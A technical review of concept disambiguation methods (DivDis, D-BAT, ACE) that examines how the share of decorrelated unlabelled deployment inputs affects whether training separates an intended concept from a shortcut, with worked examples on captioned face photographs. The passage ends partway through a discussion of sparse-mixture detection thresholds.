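# How much decorrelated deployment data concept disambiguation methods need

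## The problem and how the share of decorrelated inputs is measured

Concept disambiguation is the problem of finding which rule a classifier's designers intended when several rules fit its training data equally well. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a collection of chest X-rays in which many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin drain in place to treat it. A classifier trained on those images can learn to detect the drain, and it then does badly on untreated patients, who matter most.

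Since 2022 several research groups have tried to break such ties with unlabelled inputs from deployment. Their methods train two or more classifiers that all fit the labelled data but give different answers on the new inputs, and a person then picks the one that matches the intention. This can only work if the rules give different answers on some of the new inputs. Such inputs may be rare in practice, so it matters how many the methods need.

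### Two concepts and four combinations

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on photographs of faces with a word written across each one. Every smiling face has the word HAPPY and the label 1, and every unsmiling face has the word SAD and the label 0. These labelled photographs (the source data) contain only two of the four possible combinations of expression and word, since there are no smiling faces with SAD or unsmiling faces with HAPPY.

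After deployment, the classifier receives new unlabeled photographs, called the target data, and some of these may show the missing combinations. A smiling face captioned SAD is a decorrelated input because the two concepts, expression and caption, give it different labels. If the same face were captioned HAPPY, it would be an aligned input, since a classifier using either concept would output 1.

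The source labels don't favour either concept. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from a structural conflict, where the shortcut improves accuracy in training. Their example is the surgical ink that doctors draw around skin lesions they judge cancerous. The ink may carry information that the image of the lesion lacks, in which case the most accurate predictor has to use it. The face example has no such conflict. An expression classifier and a caption classifier would both score 100% on the source data, including any labelled photographs set aside as a test set, so the test could not distinguish them.

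The tie is exact only when the source data contain no decorrelated inputs, which is called complete correlation. If there are a few, the correlation is incomplete. Waterbirds, a standard benchmark of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, has incomplete correlation, since 240 of its 4,795 training images (5%) show a bird against the "wrong" background, according to counts given by Lee and colleagues. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) observe in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* that most earlier work on shortcuts depends on labelled exceptions like these and gives them extra weight in training. Under complete correlation, there are no exceptions to reweight. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports a similar limit for methods that compare labelled data from several environments. If the shortcut's relation to the label is the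 same in every environment, the right features can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data.

### Which concept standard training picks

Standard training fits one classifier to the source labels, and when more than one concept predicts those labels, the classifier tends to use the simpler one. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built a data set to show this. Each image stacks a handwritten digit on a small photograph, always a zero with a car or a one with a truck, so either half predicts the label. To see which half a trained network used, they randomised one half at a time. Performance fell to chance when they randomised the digits but did not change when they randomised the photographs, so the network was relying on the digits, the simpler half. Neither averaging several networks nor adversarial training, which trains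 on inputs altered to fool the network, removed the bias.

One might hope that more source data would help. An argument from data compression suggests otherwise. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a learner as choosing the predictor p with the lowest total cost

L(p) + N × D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits it takes to describe the predictor, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of excess bits per label that the predictor's errors cost. Write L_e and D_e for the expression classifier and L_c and D_c for the caption classifier, and assume that captions are simpler, so L_c is smaller than L_e. The expression classifier then costs more by

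(L_e − L_c) + N × (D_e − D_c).

Under complete correlation, both classifiers predict the source labels equally well, so D_e equals D_c and the caption classifier is preferred whatever the number of photographs, N. If the source data contain some decorrelated photographs whose labels follow the expression, D_c rises above D_e, and the expression classifier is preferred once N exceeds (L_e − L_c)/(D_c − D_e). In tests on coloured digits, Marty and colleagues found that real networks moved from one feature to another along the path the theory predicts.

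A network's preference for simple concepts can be changed. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) steered networks towards either half of similar collages by changing the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a way of ranking a network's features that makes the network use the photographs in the digit-and-photograph task. Either technique could help a developer who knows that the simple concept is the wrong one. In the face example, however, the developer could equally be building a text reader, for which the simple concept is right.

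Standard training does not always settle on a single concept. Daniels and colleagues point out that when neither concept is much simpler than the other, the default decision boundary tends to cut through the decorrelated inputs, and the classifier learns something in between. Lee and colleagues saw this in a toy task with three equally good features, where independently trained models relied on a roughly equal mix of all three.

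### Training the candidates, then choosing one

The methods for breaking the tie work in two stages. In the first, the developer trains several classifiers, at once or in sequence. These are usually called heads because they are often separate final layers on a shared network. Each head has to fit the source labels, and an extra term in the training loss rewards the heads for giving different answers on target data. Three methods recur in the literature: DivDis (Lee and colleagues), D-BAT (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022, in *Agree to Disagree*), and ACE (Daniels and colleagues). They differ mainly in the kind of disagreement they reward. If training succeeds in the faces example, one head classifies by expression and the other by caption.

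Lee and colleagues consider all functions that fit the source distribution to within a small error, and treat two of them as the same function if they give the same answer on every target input. If the target data contain only smiling faces captioned HAPPY and unsmiling faces captioned SAD, the expression classifier and the caption classifier count as the same function, and rewarding disagreement cannot meaningfully separate them. Adding a single smiling face captioned SAD is enough to make them count as different functions, but training procedures mostly cannot make use of just one such photograph.

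Unlabelled photographs cannot reveal which concept the developer meant, however many there are, so a person has to supply that information in the second stage. Lee and colleagues rank the target inputs by how strongly the heads disagree on them, ask for labels on the top few, and keep the head that gets most of them right. They used 16 labels by default, but one was enough in the digit-and-photograph task. For the faces, a developer who labels one smiling SAD photograph "1" has chosen the expression head. Lee and colleagues also produced heat maps of the image region each head relied on, which let a person choose a head from a source image alone, without labelling any target inputs. Pagliardini and colleagues suggest that a user can also average the heads instead of choosing one, so that their disagreement shows up as uncertainty.

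The second stage takes little effort, but it can only select from the heads that the first has produced. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) regard the first stage as the critical one because labelling cannot recover the intended concept if no head has learned it. It is also the stage that depends on how common decorrelated inputs are.

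### The mix rate

Daniels and colleagues call that frequency the mix rate. For two concepts C₁ and C₂ it is the probability that they give different labels to an input x drawn from the target distribution:

r = P(C₁(x) ≠ C₂(x)).

With more than two concepts, an input counts as decorrelated if at least two of them disagree on it. A mix rate of 0 means the target data look like completely correlated source data, and a mix rate of 1 means every target input is decorrelated.

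As a running example, take 1,000 target photographs at a mix rate of 10%, evenly split within each kind:

| | Caption HAPPY | Caption SAD |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 450 (aligned) | 50 (decorrelated) |
| Not smiling | 50 (decorrelated) | 450 (aligned) |

The even split is a convenience, and in real data the rates of the decorrelated combinations can differ widely. Daniels and colleagues also define a separate rate for each combination. In their version of CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which the concepts are hair colour and gender, one decorrelated combination makes up 49% of the target data and the other 1%. With the same proportions and a mix rate of 10%, a sample of 1,000 photographs would contain about 98 of one combination and 2 of the other.

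The mix rate is the share of target inputs that are decorrelated, not their absolute number. A hundred decorrelated photographs are 10% of 1,000 inputs but 1% of 10,000. Collecting more target data at a fixed mix rate adds decorrelated inputs, but the share determines how many the network processes at each training step. Daniels and colleagues' networks process 64 target inputs per step, so at a mix rate of 10% about six of them are decorrelated, however large the whole collection is.

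The number of labels is a separate quantity. The 1,000 photographs in the running example are unlabelled, and the first stage needs no labels. In the second stage, a label on an aligned photograph doesn't help choose between the heads if both give the same answer. A developer who labelled 16 photographs at random would find fewer than two decorrelated ones on average, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer to request labels for the inputs on which the heads disagree.

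### Converting between the papers' measures

The literature has no common unit for this share, and some of the names are confusingly similar. Benoit and colleagues use a "spurious ratio", the share of inputs on which the shortcut and the true labelling agree, so for two concepts it is 1 minus the mix rate. Lee and colleagues vary a "mix ratio", which differs from the mix rate because it describes the labelled source data. It is 0 when the source data are completely correlated and 1 when they have the same distribution as the target data. Some discussions instead use the correlation coefficient between the concepts, which equals 1 minus twice the mix rate if each concept takes its two values equally often, as in the running example.

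| Measure | Data it describes | In terms of the mix rate r | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix rate | Target | r | 0.10 |
| Spurious ratio | Target, in the experiments that vary it | 1 − r | 0.90 |
| Correlation of balanced concepts | Target | 1 − 2r | 0.80 |
| Mix ratio | Source | No conversion | 0 |

Benoit and colleagues therefore use a ratio of 0 for unlabelled data in which every input is decorrelated, while Lee and colleagues use it for labelled data in which no input is.

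### Why 75% can mean failure

Average accuracy can also be misleading. A common way to score a pair of heads is to test one on each concept, weight the four combinations equally, and average the two results. Suppose both heads have learned to classify by caption. The head tested on captions scores 100%. The head tested on expressions is right on the two aligned combinations and wrong on the two decorrelated ones, so it scores 50%. The average is 75%, even though the pair has not separated the two concepts.

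Any two identical heads that handle aligned photographs correctly also score 75%, including two that have learned the same blend of the concepts. On a decorrelated photograph one concept requires the answer 1 and the other 0, so a shared answer is always right for exactly one of them. A pair can score below 75%, for instance if its heads have learned to disagree on aligned photographs as well, but only the part of a score above 75% is evidence that the heads have separated the concepts. Daniels and colleagues use test labels to match heads to concepts, so their scores do not reflect the risk of picking the wrong head.

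Equal weighting matters because accuracy on the unweighted target data would overstate how well the pair performs. At a mix rate of 10%, a pair in which both members read the caption would score 100% on captions and 90% on expressions, an average of 95%. In general, such a pair averages 1 − r/2, where r is the mix rate, so its score rises as decorrelated inputs become rarer, even though it has completely failed to separate the two concepts.

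Other experiments score only one classifier, the best head, on the intended concept. On balanced test data, a classifier that relies only on the shortcut then scores 50%. By this measure, Lee and colleagues report more than 75% for DivDis on the completely correlated digit-and-photograph task, where standard training did no better than guessing.

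## What each training loss assumes about the share of decorrelated inputs

DivDis, D-BAT and ACE each add a different target term to the ordinary loss on the source labels (the source loss) to reward disagreement between heads. Each term is lowest at a certain amount of disagreement. If the two concepts disagree less than that, the term is lower for heads that also disagree on photographs where expression and caption agree.

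Daniels and colleagues make this precise using the idea of a proper loss, from forecasting theory. The true pair of heads is one in which head 1 is exactly the expression classifier, head 2 is exactly the caption classifier, and both are fully confident. A loss is proper if no other pair of heads gets a lower value than the true pair. Under complete correlation, the source loss is always proper because the true pair fits every source label. Whether the target term is proper depends on the mix rate.

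In the formulas below, h₁(x) and h₂(x) are the probabilities that heads 1 and 2 give to label 1 on input x, so 1 − h₁(x) and 1 − h₂(x) are the probabilities they give to label 0. All logarithms are natural.

### DivDis: statistical independence

DivDis trains heads whose answers on the target data are statistically independent, so that one head's answer on a photograph gives no clue to the other's. In each training step, the program draws a batch of labelled source photographs and a batch of unlabelled target photographs and runs both through the network. On the target batch it estimates how often each combination of answers occurs. P(1,0), for example, is the average of h₁(x)(1 − h₂(x)) over the batch, and P₁(1), the share of photographs that head 1 labels 1, is the average of h₁(x). From these averages it computes the mutual information

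I = Σ P(a,b) × log[P(a,b) / (P₁(a) × P₂(b))],

where the sum runs over the four combinations of an answer a from head 1 and an answer b from head 2. I is zero if the heads are independent and positive otherwise.

Mutual information alone has a trivial solution. A head that labels every target photograph 1 is independent of any other head, whatever it has learned from the source data. Lee and colleagues therefore add an optional penalty on label proportions, which for head 1 is

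R₁ = Σ P₁(a) × log[P₁(a) / π(a)].

Here π(a) is the share of label a that the developer expects in the target data. Its share in the source data will do if the two are likely to be similar. The step ends with an update of the shared network and both heads together, in the direction that reduces

source loss + λ₁ × I + λ₂ × (R₁ + R₂).

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two terms. Lee and colleagues used a λ₁ of 10 for most tasks and 1,000 for a text task. Each step takes about twice as much computation as in standard training, since the network processes two batches instead of one.

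Lee and colleagues chose independence over total disagreement because two heads can disagree on every input and still rely on the same features. This happens when one head always gives the opposite of the other's answer.

The price of this choice is that DivDis is proper at only one mix rate. Let p be the share of target inputs on which the first concept is positive, q the share on which the second is, and s the share on which both are. Only the first concept is positive on a share p − s, and only the second on a share q − s, so the mix rate is r = p + q − 2s. Mutual information cannot be negative, and some pairs of heads bring it to zero (any pair with a constant head does). The true pair therefore reaches the minimum only if the two concepts are themselves independent. For two yes-or-no concepts this means s = pq, which gives a mix rate of

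r* = p + q − 2pq = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

Conversely, if the mix rate equals r*, then s must equal pq, the concepts are independent, and the true pair scores zero.

If each concept is positive on 50% of inputs, r* is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 50%. If each is positive on only 10%, r* is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%, so DivDis can suit a fairly low mix rate when both concepts are rare.

In real data, r* may also change with the mix rate, because adding decorrelated inputs changes the label frequencies. Daniels and colleagues calculated r* for the data sets in their experiments. In their CelebA data, r* is 40% at a mix rate of 10% and rises to equal the mix rate at 75%. In a data set of sentence pairs, where the concepts are contradiction and the presence of negation words, r* is 21% at a mix rate of 10% and equals the mix rate at 50%.

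The proof covers the mutual information but not the penalty on label proportions. If the developer sets π wrongly, for instance because smiles are rarer in deployment than in the source data, the penalty raises the true pair's loss even at the right mix rate.

### D-BAT: disagreement on every input

D-BAT uses separate networks and trains them one after the other. The first is a standard classifier fitted to the source labels. Pagliardini and colleagues then freeze it and train a second network from random starting weights. Each step draws labelled source photographs and unlabelled target photographs, and updates the second network to reduce

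source loss of head 2 + α × A,

where α is a weight and A is the average, over the target photographs, of

−log[h₁(x)(1 − h₂(x)) + (1 − h₁(x))h₂(x)].

The expression in square brackets is the probability that the heads would disagree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The penalty is zero when this probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. A third head would be trained the same way, with the penalty averaged over the first two.

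Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training both networks at once, but found it unstable. It tended to produce two fairly complex classifiers and fail to find the simplest one, which may be the one the developer intended.

D-BAT's argument for total disagreement is a worst-case one, and it assumes that at least one classifier is optimal on both the source and the target data. The first network's error on the target data can then be no larger than its greatest possible disagreement with a classifier that fits the source labels. The second network is trained to try to find the classifier that disagrees most. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) groups D-BAT with other methods that look for models which agree on training data and disagree elsewhere. It reports that some of the smooth losses these methods use are inconsistent, meaning that minimising the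 loss does not guarantee the greatest disagreement. This problem is separate from properness, which concerns whether the greatest disagreement is the right aim.

D-BAT's target term, A, is proper only at a mix rate of 100%. A averages costs that are never negative, so it is zero only if the heads are certain to disagree on every target input. Its minimum is zero because some pairs do this, such as any fully confident head and its exact opposite. The true pair reaches that minimum if and only if the two concepts disagree on every target input, which is a mix rate of 100%.

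Pagliardini and colleagues criticise mutual information for how it scores the true pair when every unlabelled input is decorrelated and the labels are balanced. Each concept's answer then perfectly predicts the other's, so mutual information reaches its maximum of log 2 (about 0.69) and DivDis gives the true pair the worst possible score. The criticism is correct for a mix rate of 100%. At 50% with balanced labels, the positions are reversed, and the true pair scores perfectly under DivDis and badly under D-BAT. A further objection is that mutual information has to be estimated from all or most of the data, while A is a simple sum over inputs. This objection does not depend on the mix rate.

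### ACE: a quota of disagreements

The user tells ACE how much disagreement to assume by supplying a lower bound on the mix rate. By default, ACE divides this bound evenly between the decorrelated combinations, or groups. The faces example has two groups, so for a batch of N target photographs and a bound b, each group has a quota of k = N × b/2, rounded down.

A training step begins by computing two scores for each target photograph. One is h₁(x)(1 − h₂(x)), the probability that head 1 answers 1 and head 2 answers 0. The other is (1 − h₁(x))h₂(x), the probability of the reverse. The program selects the k photographs with the highest score of each kind, in sets T₁₀ and T₀₁, and treats the corresponding answers as if they were labels. Such labels, which come from a model's own predictions, are known as pseudo-labels. The target term is the ordinary classification loss on them:

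(1/k) Σ over T₁₀ of [−log h₁(x) − log(1 − h₂(x))] + (1/k) Σ over T₀₁ of [−log(1 − h₁(x)) − log h₂(x)].

The program multiplies this term by a weight, adds the source loss, and updates both heads together. It then selects new photographs from the next batch. Photographs outside the selection add nothing to the target term, so the heads can agree on them without increasing it. The procedure amplifies existing differences between the heads by making them more confident on the photographs where they already disagree most.

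The quota starts at zero and rises in a straight line. After t of T scheduled steps, the bound in force is

b × min(t/T, 1),

and Daniels and colleagues update it after each pass through the data. Early in training, therefore, only the photographs with the strongest disagreement receive pseudo-labels.

ACE is proper exactly when no group's quota is larger than the group. For each group, the true pair gives a score of 1 to every photograph in the group and 0 to every other photograph. If the quotas are small enough, the top k photographs are all members, so the pseudo-labels match the true pair's answers and the loss is zero, its lowest possible value. If a quota exceeds the number of members, the selection has to include a photograph from outside the group. At least one head of the true pair assigns zero probability to that photograph's pseudo-label, so the loss is above zero, while a pair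 that wrongly disagreed on enough photographs to fill the quota would have a loss of zero.

The condition applies to each group separately, which makes the even split risky. With CelebA's proportions and a mix rate of 10%, the rarer group has only about 2 members in 1,000 photographs. A bound of 10% sets a quota of 50 for each group, so 48 of the rarer group's 50 pseudo-labels would be wrong even though the overall bound is correct. Daniels and colleagues also have an aggregated variant, which ranks both kinds of disagreement in a single list and selects the top N × b, rounded up, from either group. With the CelebA proportions, all 100 photographs selected could be genuine cases. However, the heads could fill the quota with only one kind of disagreement. Daniels and colleagues used the aggregated version on their three imbalanced data sets and separate quotas on the three balanced ones, and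 found that each version did better on the data it was meant for.

The proof also treats the target data as one fixed set, while in practice the program fills the quotas batch by batch. With batches of 64 photographs and a bound of 10%, the quota is three per group. If each group makes up 5% of the target data, about 37% of batches will contain fewer than three members of a given group, so some pseudo-labels will be wrong when the bound equals the true mix rate. A somewhat lower bound would leave a margin for this variation.

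### The running example at 10%

In the running example, where 100 of the 1,000 target photographs are decorrelated, the mutual information of the true pair is

0.9 × log(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 × log(0.05/0.25) ≈ 0.37 nats,

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.

This would fall to zero for a different pair of heads, in which the expression head is unchanged and the caption head gives the wrong answer on 200 of the 450 smiling HAPPY photographs and 200 of the 450 unsmiling SAD ones. The four combinations of answers would then occur 250 times each, so the heads would be independent and the label proportions still balanced. DivDis's target term gives this pair a perfect score, although the caption head is right on only 56% of the aligned photographs.

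| Target term | Disagreements needed for the lowest loss | Of these, invented | Loss of the true pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis (balanced labels) | 500 | 400 | 0.37 |
| D-BAT | 1,000 | 900 | Unlimited |
| ACE 0.5 | At least 500 | At least 400 | Unlimited |
| ACE 0.1 | At least 100 | None required | 0 |

The losses are unlimited only because the heads are assumed to be fully confident. If both heads of the true pair put 99% on their answers, D-BAT's loss is about 3.9 on each aligned photograph and 0.02 on each decorrelated one, for an average of about 3.5. If the second head instead put 50% on each label for every target photograph, the average would be only 0.69. At this mix rate, D-BAT's target term is therefore much lower for an undecided second head than for the correct one.

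ACE 0.5 is no better than DivDis in what it assumes about the share of decorrelated inputs. ACE's advantage at low mix rates depends on the user choosing a low bound. Daniels and colleagues' measurements of accuracy at different mix rates broadly follow this pattern.

### How far the source labels prevent invented disagreements

The results on properness apply only to the target term. In training, the source loss counteracts this term, because aligned target photographs resemble source photographs and a head that misclassifies one kind may also misclassify the other.

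A small calculation for D-BAT shows how strong this pull can be. Suppose that the second network cannot tell aligned target photographs from source photographs, and that it gives their correct label a probability u. Suppose also that the first network is certain of that label. At a mix rate r, these photographs contribute

−log u − α(1 − r) × log(1 − u)

to the total loss. The minimum is at u = 1/(1 + α(1 − r)). With a mix rate of 10% and an α of 1, u is 53%, so the second network barely prefers the correct label. With an α of 0.01, u is 99%. No source label applies to the decorrelated photographs, so even a small α can push the network towards disagreement there. In principle, then, D-BAT with a small weight could separate the concepts at a mix rate far below 100%.

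Pagliardini and colleagues found that the best α ranged from 1 down to one millionth, and that smaller values worked better when the unlabelled data were close to the training data. They also acknowledge a weakness in this defence, which is that a large network can overfit the unlabelled data and disagree on them in ways unrelated to how it classifies the source data. When Benoit and colleagues tuned α separately for each mix rate, D-BAT still did best at a mix rate of 100% and DivDis at 50%.

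Pagliardini and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 describes a case in which the source labels give complete protection. It concerns inputs with only two yes-or-no features, which always agree with each other and with the label in the source data. In terms of the faces, suppose that the first network has learned to classify by caption and that the unlabelled data consist half of smiling faces captioned SAD and half of unsmiling faces captioned HAPPY. D-BAT's target term is then

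½ × [−log h₂(smiling, SAD) − log(1 − h₂(not smiling, HAPPY))].

The loss is lowest when the second network outputs 1 for the smiling face and 0 for the unsmiling one. The source labels determine its outputs on the other two combinations, so it must be the expression classifier.

The proof uses unlabelled data with a mix rate of 100%. Pagliardini and colleagues state the requirement more loosely, as unlabelled data that include some inputs where the features disagree. The looser version is reasonable in the theorem's simplified setting, where an input consists only of its two features. An aligned target input is then identical to a source input, so any network that fits the source labels must give it the same output. Aligned inputs would add loss that no second network could avoid, and the expression classifier would still be the best available. Real photographs have many other features, which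 a network can use to treat an aligned target photograph differently from a source photograph. Daniels and colleagues' proof allows for any such treatment, so its condition is much stricter.

Benoit and colleagues analyse a case between these extremes in their Proposition 1. The inputs are points in a square, and each classifier's boundary is a straight line through the centre. The labelled points fill the top left and bottom right quadrants. The intended boundary is vertical and the shortcut's is horizontal, so both separate the labelled points perfectly, but the two classifiers disagree in the other two quadrants. They assume that the first classifier has learned the shortcut, and examine how the second classifier's boundary depends on the share of unlabelled points that fall in those two quadrants. For DivDis, they use a variant called DivDis-Seq, which trains the heads in sequence as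 D-BAT does.

| Mix rate | Second boundary under DivDis-Seq | Second boundary under D-BAT |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 45° (diagonal) | 90° (intended) |
| 75% | 56° | Past 90° |
| 50% | 90° (intended) | 180° (shortcut with labels swapped) |

The angles run anticlockwise from the shortcut's horizontal boundary. The DivDis-Seq line settles where it disagrees with the shortcut on exactly half of the unlabelled points, at an angle β with

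cot β = (2r − 1)/r,

where r is the mix rate. At 100% it has to cut through the middle of the decorrelated points to do so, which produces a blend of the two concepts. D-BAT has the opposite trouble. As the mix rate falls from 100%, its line turns past the intended boundary and begins to misclassify labelled points. At 50% it contradicts all of them. In the proof, where classifiers are fully confident, D-BAT's line jumps to 180° as soon as aligned points appear. In experiments with 500 labelled and 5,000 unlabelled points, Benoit and colleagues saw it turn gradually. They found the same pattern with a small neural network in place of the straight line.

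The proposition covers only mix rates from 50% to 100%, but the geometry suggests what happens when decorrelated inputs are rarer. Any line that fits the labelled points must agree with the shortcut on every aligned point, so at these mix rates it cannot disagree with the shortcut on half of the unlabelled data. It comes closest by disagreeing on all the decorrelated points, and the line that does this is the intended boundary. If fitting the source labels were an absolute requirement, DivDis-Seq would find the intended classifier at any mix rate between zero and 50%, and D-BAT would find it at any mix rate above zero.

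Low mix rates are therefore difficult only to the extent that the heads can predict labels for aligned target inputs that differ from those the source labels imply. This can happen if the weight on disagreement is large enough to override the source loss, or if the network is flexible enough to satisfy both terms at once. Deep networks usually are that flexible, so the loss's assumption about the share of decorrelated inputs matters a great deal.

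### Why a proper loss is not enough

A proper loss guarantees that no pair of heads gets a lower loss than the true pair, but other pairs can tie with it. A strictly proper loss would rule out ties, but none of the three target terms is strictly proper. Daniels and colleagues point out that standard training is also proper. The true pair fits the source labels perfectly, but so do two copies of the caption classifier, so the two pairs tie.

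Even at DivDis's ideal mix rate, many different pairs of heads reach zero loss. Any two independent heads with the right label proportions do so, whether or not they correspond to expression and caption. A head that is undecided on every target photograph is also independent of the other head, and it satisfies the penalty on label proportions when π is 50% for each label. D-BAT at a mix rate of 100% allows fewer solutions. If the first head has learned one concept, the second must give the other concept's answers on the target data to disagree with it completely. But if the first head has learned a blend of the two concepts, the second learns the opposite blend, and this pair also reaches zero loss.

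ACE does not penalise the true pair of heads when the assumed lower bound on the mix rate is too low, but more wrong pairs then tie with it. Suppose the user in the running example sets the bound at 2%, well below the true mix rate. The quotas are then 10 photographs in each direction. Two heads that both classify by caption, but differ on 20 photographs for some incidental reason, would score zero. At a bound of zero, the target term disappears and ACE becomes standard training.

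Raising the bound to exactly 10% removes some of these ties but not all. The loss counts disagreements regardless of which photographs they occur on, so a pair of heads that disagreed on 100 aligned photographs and agreed on the 100 decorrelated ones would also fill the quotas. ACE's training procedure makes this unlikely, because it starts from the photographs on which the heads already differ most, and its pseudo-labels push the boundary between the two answers away from places where many inputs lie close together. Daniels and colleagues expect this to favour human concepts because they assume such concepts divide the data along natural gaps. They acknowledge that heads may learn to disagree based on unrelated features while still fitting the source labels.

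## How many inputs and labels are enough in principle

Even if a target term assumes the right mix rate, training can fail because too few decorrelated inputs turn up. If a developer draws n target inputs at random at a mix rate r, the chance that none of them is decorrelated is

(1 − r)ⁿ.

At a mix rate of 0.1%, about 37% of collections of 1,000 photographs would contain no decorrelated photographs, and so nothing that separates expression from caption. For a 95% chance of at least one decorrelated photograph, a collection needs 29 photographs at a mix rate of 10%, 299 at 1% and 2,995 at 0.1%, or roughly 3/r, where r is the mix rate.

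A developer can usually collect that many unlabelled photographs, since they are often cheap. However, training uses them in small batches, and at a mix rate of 1%, a batch of 64 has a 53% chance of containing no decorrelated photograph. At a mix rate of 10%, the chance is only about 0.1%. DivDis and D-BAT still reward disagreement on a batch with no decorrelated photographs, even though any disagreement there is spurious.

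### ACE's quota at a batch size of 64

Small batches also cause a problem for ACE, which rounds the quota for each decorrelated combination down to a whole number of examples. With the batches of 64 that Daniels and colleagues use for images and text, the quota is zero whenever the assumed lower bound is below 1/32, or about 3%. Applied literally, the published formula then selects no examples, so ACE has no target term.

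The rounding also affects higher bounds. A bound of 6% gives a quota of one photograph per combination, the same as a bound of 3.2%. A bound of 10% gives two quotas of three photographs, which add up to 9.4% of the batch. Because the bound starts at zero and rises during training, the quotas of ACE 0.1 stay at zero for roughly the first third of the schedule.

A program could enforce a minimum quota of one, but this would require too much disagreement when decorrelated inputs are rare. At a mix rate of 1%, split evenly, 73% of batches contain no member of a given combination, so at least 73% of the pseudo-labels would be wrong. The aggregated variant rounds up, so it always selects at least one photograph per batch. With a bound of 1% and the same mix rate, at least 53% of its selections would be wrong.

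### Larger batches or a stored pool

Larger batches should reduce the rounding problem, although this is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result. A bound of 1% gives a quota of one per combination once the batch reaches 200 photographs. If the true mix rate is 1%, about 37% of those batches lack a member of a given combination. With 2,000 photographs per batch, the user could set the bound at 0.5% to leave a margin. The quota would then be five per combination. At the same true mix rate, a batch would contain ten members of a given combination on average, and about 3% of batches would fall short of the quota for that combination.

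A loss that depends on a whole batch can be used even when memory can't hold the whole batch for the update. Daniels and colleagues describe a way to do this for their language-model experiments, though it takes extra computation. The program first runs the full batch without tracking gradients. It then reruns the batch in small pieces with gradients, each time replacing the old outputs for that piece with the new ones.

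Another option would be to store the latest disagreement scores for the whole target collection and fill the quotas from that pool. A pool of 10,000 photographs at a mix rate of 1% has about 50 members of each combination, so chance variation matters less. Such a pool is also closer to the fixed data set in the proof that ACE is proper. However, the stored scores go out of date as the heads change, so the program would have to refresh them regularly.

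For DivDis and D-BAT, larger batches would mainly make the estimates less noisy, because their target terms depend on the proportion of disagreements, which is the same on average in a batch of 64 and a batch of 2,000. Even for ACE, a larger pool brings more aligned photographs along with the decorrelated ones. If 100 photographs in a pool of 10,000 are decorrelated, ACE has to pick them out from 9,900 aligned ones.

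### Why more inputs cannot guarantee the right heads

Benoit and colleagues' Proposition 2 rules out any guarantee based on numbers alone. Suppose there are n target inputs and the network can give them any labels while still fitting the source data. Then there is a set of 2n − 1 heads in which any two agree on at most half of the target inputs, yet no head is right on more than half of them.

Four photographs are enough to see how this works. Say their correct labels are 1100. There are seven other ways to label them with an even number of 1s:

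0000, 1111, 1010, 0101, 1001, 0110 and 0011.

Any two of these agree on at most two photographs, so they are diverse by the proposition's standard. But 0011 is wrong on all four photographs, and each of the others is right on exactly two.

The general proof uses the Hadamard code, a set of 2n strings of n bits in which any two strings differ in at least half of their positions. Flipping the same positions in every string preserves these differences, so we can choose flips that turn one string into the correct labelling. Each of the other 2n − 1 strings then differs from that labelling in at least half of the positions. Benoit and colleagues state the result for any n, but the code exists only for some n. These include every power of two, which is enough for the argument.

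With 1,024 target photographs, 2,047 heads could therefore meet a diversity requirement even though none of them does better than guessing. Adding photographs makes this worse because it increases the number of possible useless heads.

The proposition shows that bad sets exist, but not that training is likely to find one. Two heads are enough in most published experiments, which would be surprising if training chose freely among all the labellings that fit. Benoit and colleagues conclude that inductive bias must be part of the reason. To check, they used the agreement score, which is the rate at which two networks trained on the same labels from different random starts agree on new inputs. The score is high when a labelling suits the training procedure. The heads that D-BAT and DivDis found were diverse, and by this measure they were also well aligned with the networks' inductive bias.

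A restricted set of classifiers makes the task much easier. When Lee and colleagues trained 20 heads on points in a square and allowed only straight boundaries, the heads together covered the range of boundaries that fit the source data. Deep networks have no such restriction, and extra heads do little to make up for the lack of a suitable inductive bias. In one test by Benoit and colleagues on a completely correlated version of Waterbirds, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy was 57.1% with either two or five heads.

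### How rare a subgroup can be and still be detected

A helpful inductive bias tends to give decorrelated inputs higher disagreement scores than aligned ones. But if the decorrelated inputs are rare enough, they may still go undetected among the aligned ones. Statisticians have worked out when this happens in a simpler setting, detecting sparse mixtures.

Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, consider n independent scores. Most come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but a share r may come from one with the same standard deviation and a higher mean, μ. The task is to decide whether this subgroup exists.

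Their test builds on an idea of the statistician John Tukey. It converts each score to a p-value, the probability that an ordinary score would be at least that high. If there is no subgroup, about 5% of the p-values fall below 0.05, about 1% below 0.01, and so on. The higher criticism statistic measures the excess at each level α in standard deviations and takes the largest:

HC = max over α of √n × [(share of p-values below α) − α] / √(α(1 − α)).

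In one simulation, Donoho and Jin hid 1,000 shifted scores among a million, a share of 0.1%, with μ at about 2.04. The statistic clearly separated these data sets from ones with no shifted scores. By a short calculation, about 22 ordinary scores should exceed 4.08, twice μ, and the shifted scores should add about 21 more. The total of 43 is more than four standard deviations above the 22 expected by chance. Counting scores above μ itself gives a weaker signal, an excess of about 3.4 standard deviations, because so many ordinary scores lie there.

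The theory gives an exact boundary in the limit of large n. Write the share as r = n^(−β) and the gap as μ = √(2a log n), so that a larger β means a rarer subgroup and a larger a means a more distinct one. Reliable detection is possible if a is above

- β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4
- (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between 3/4 and 1

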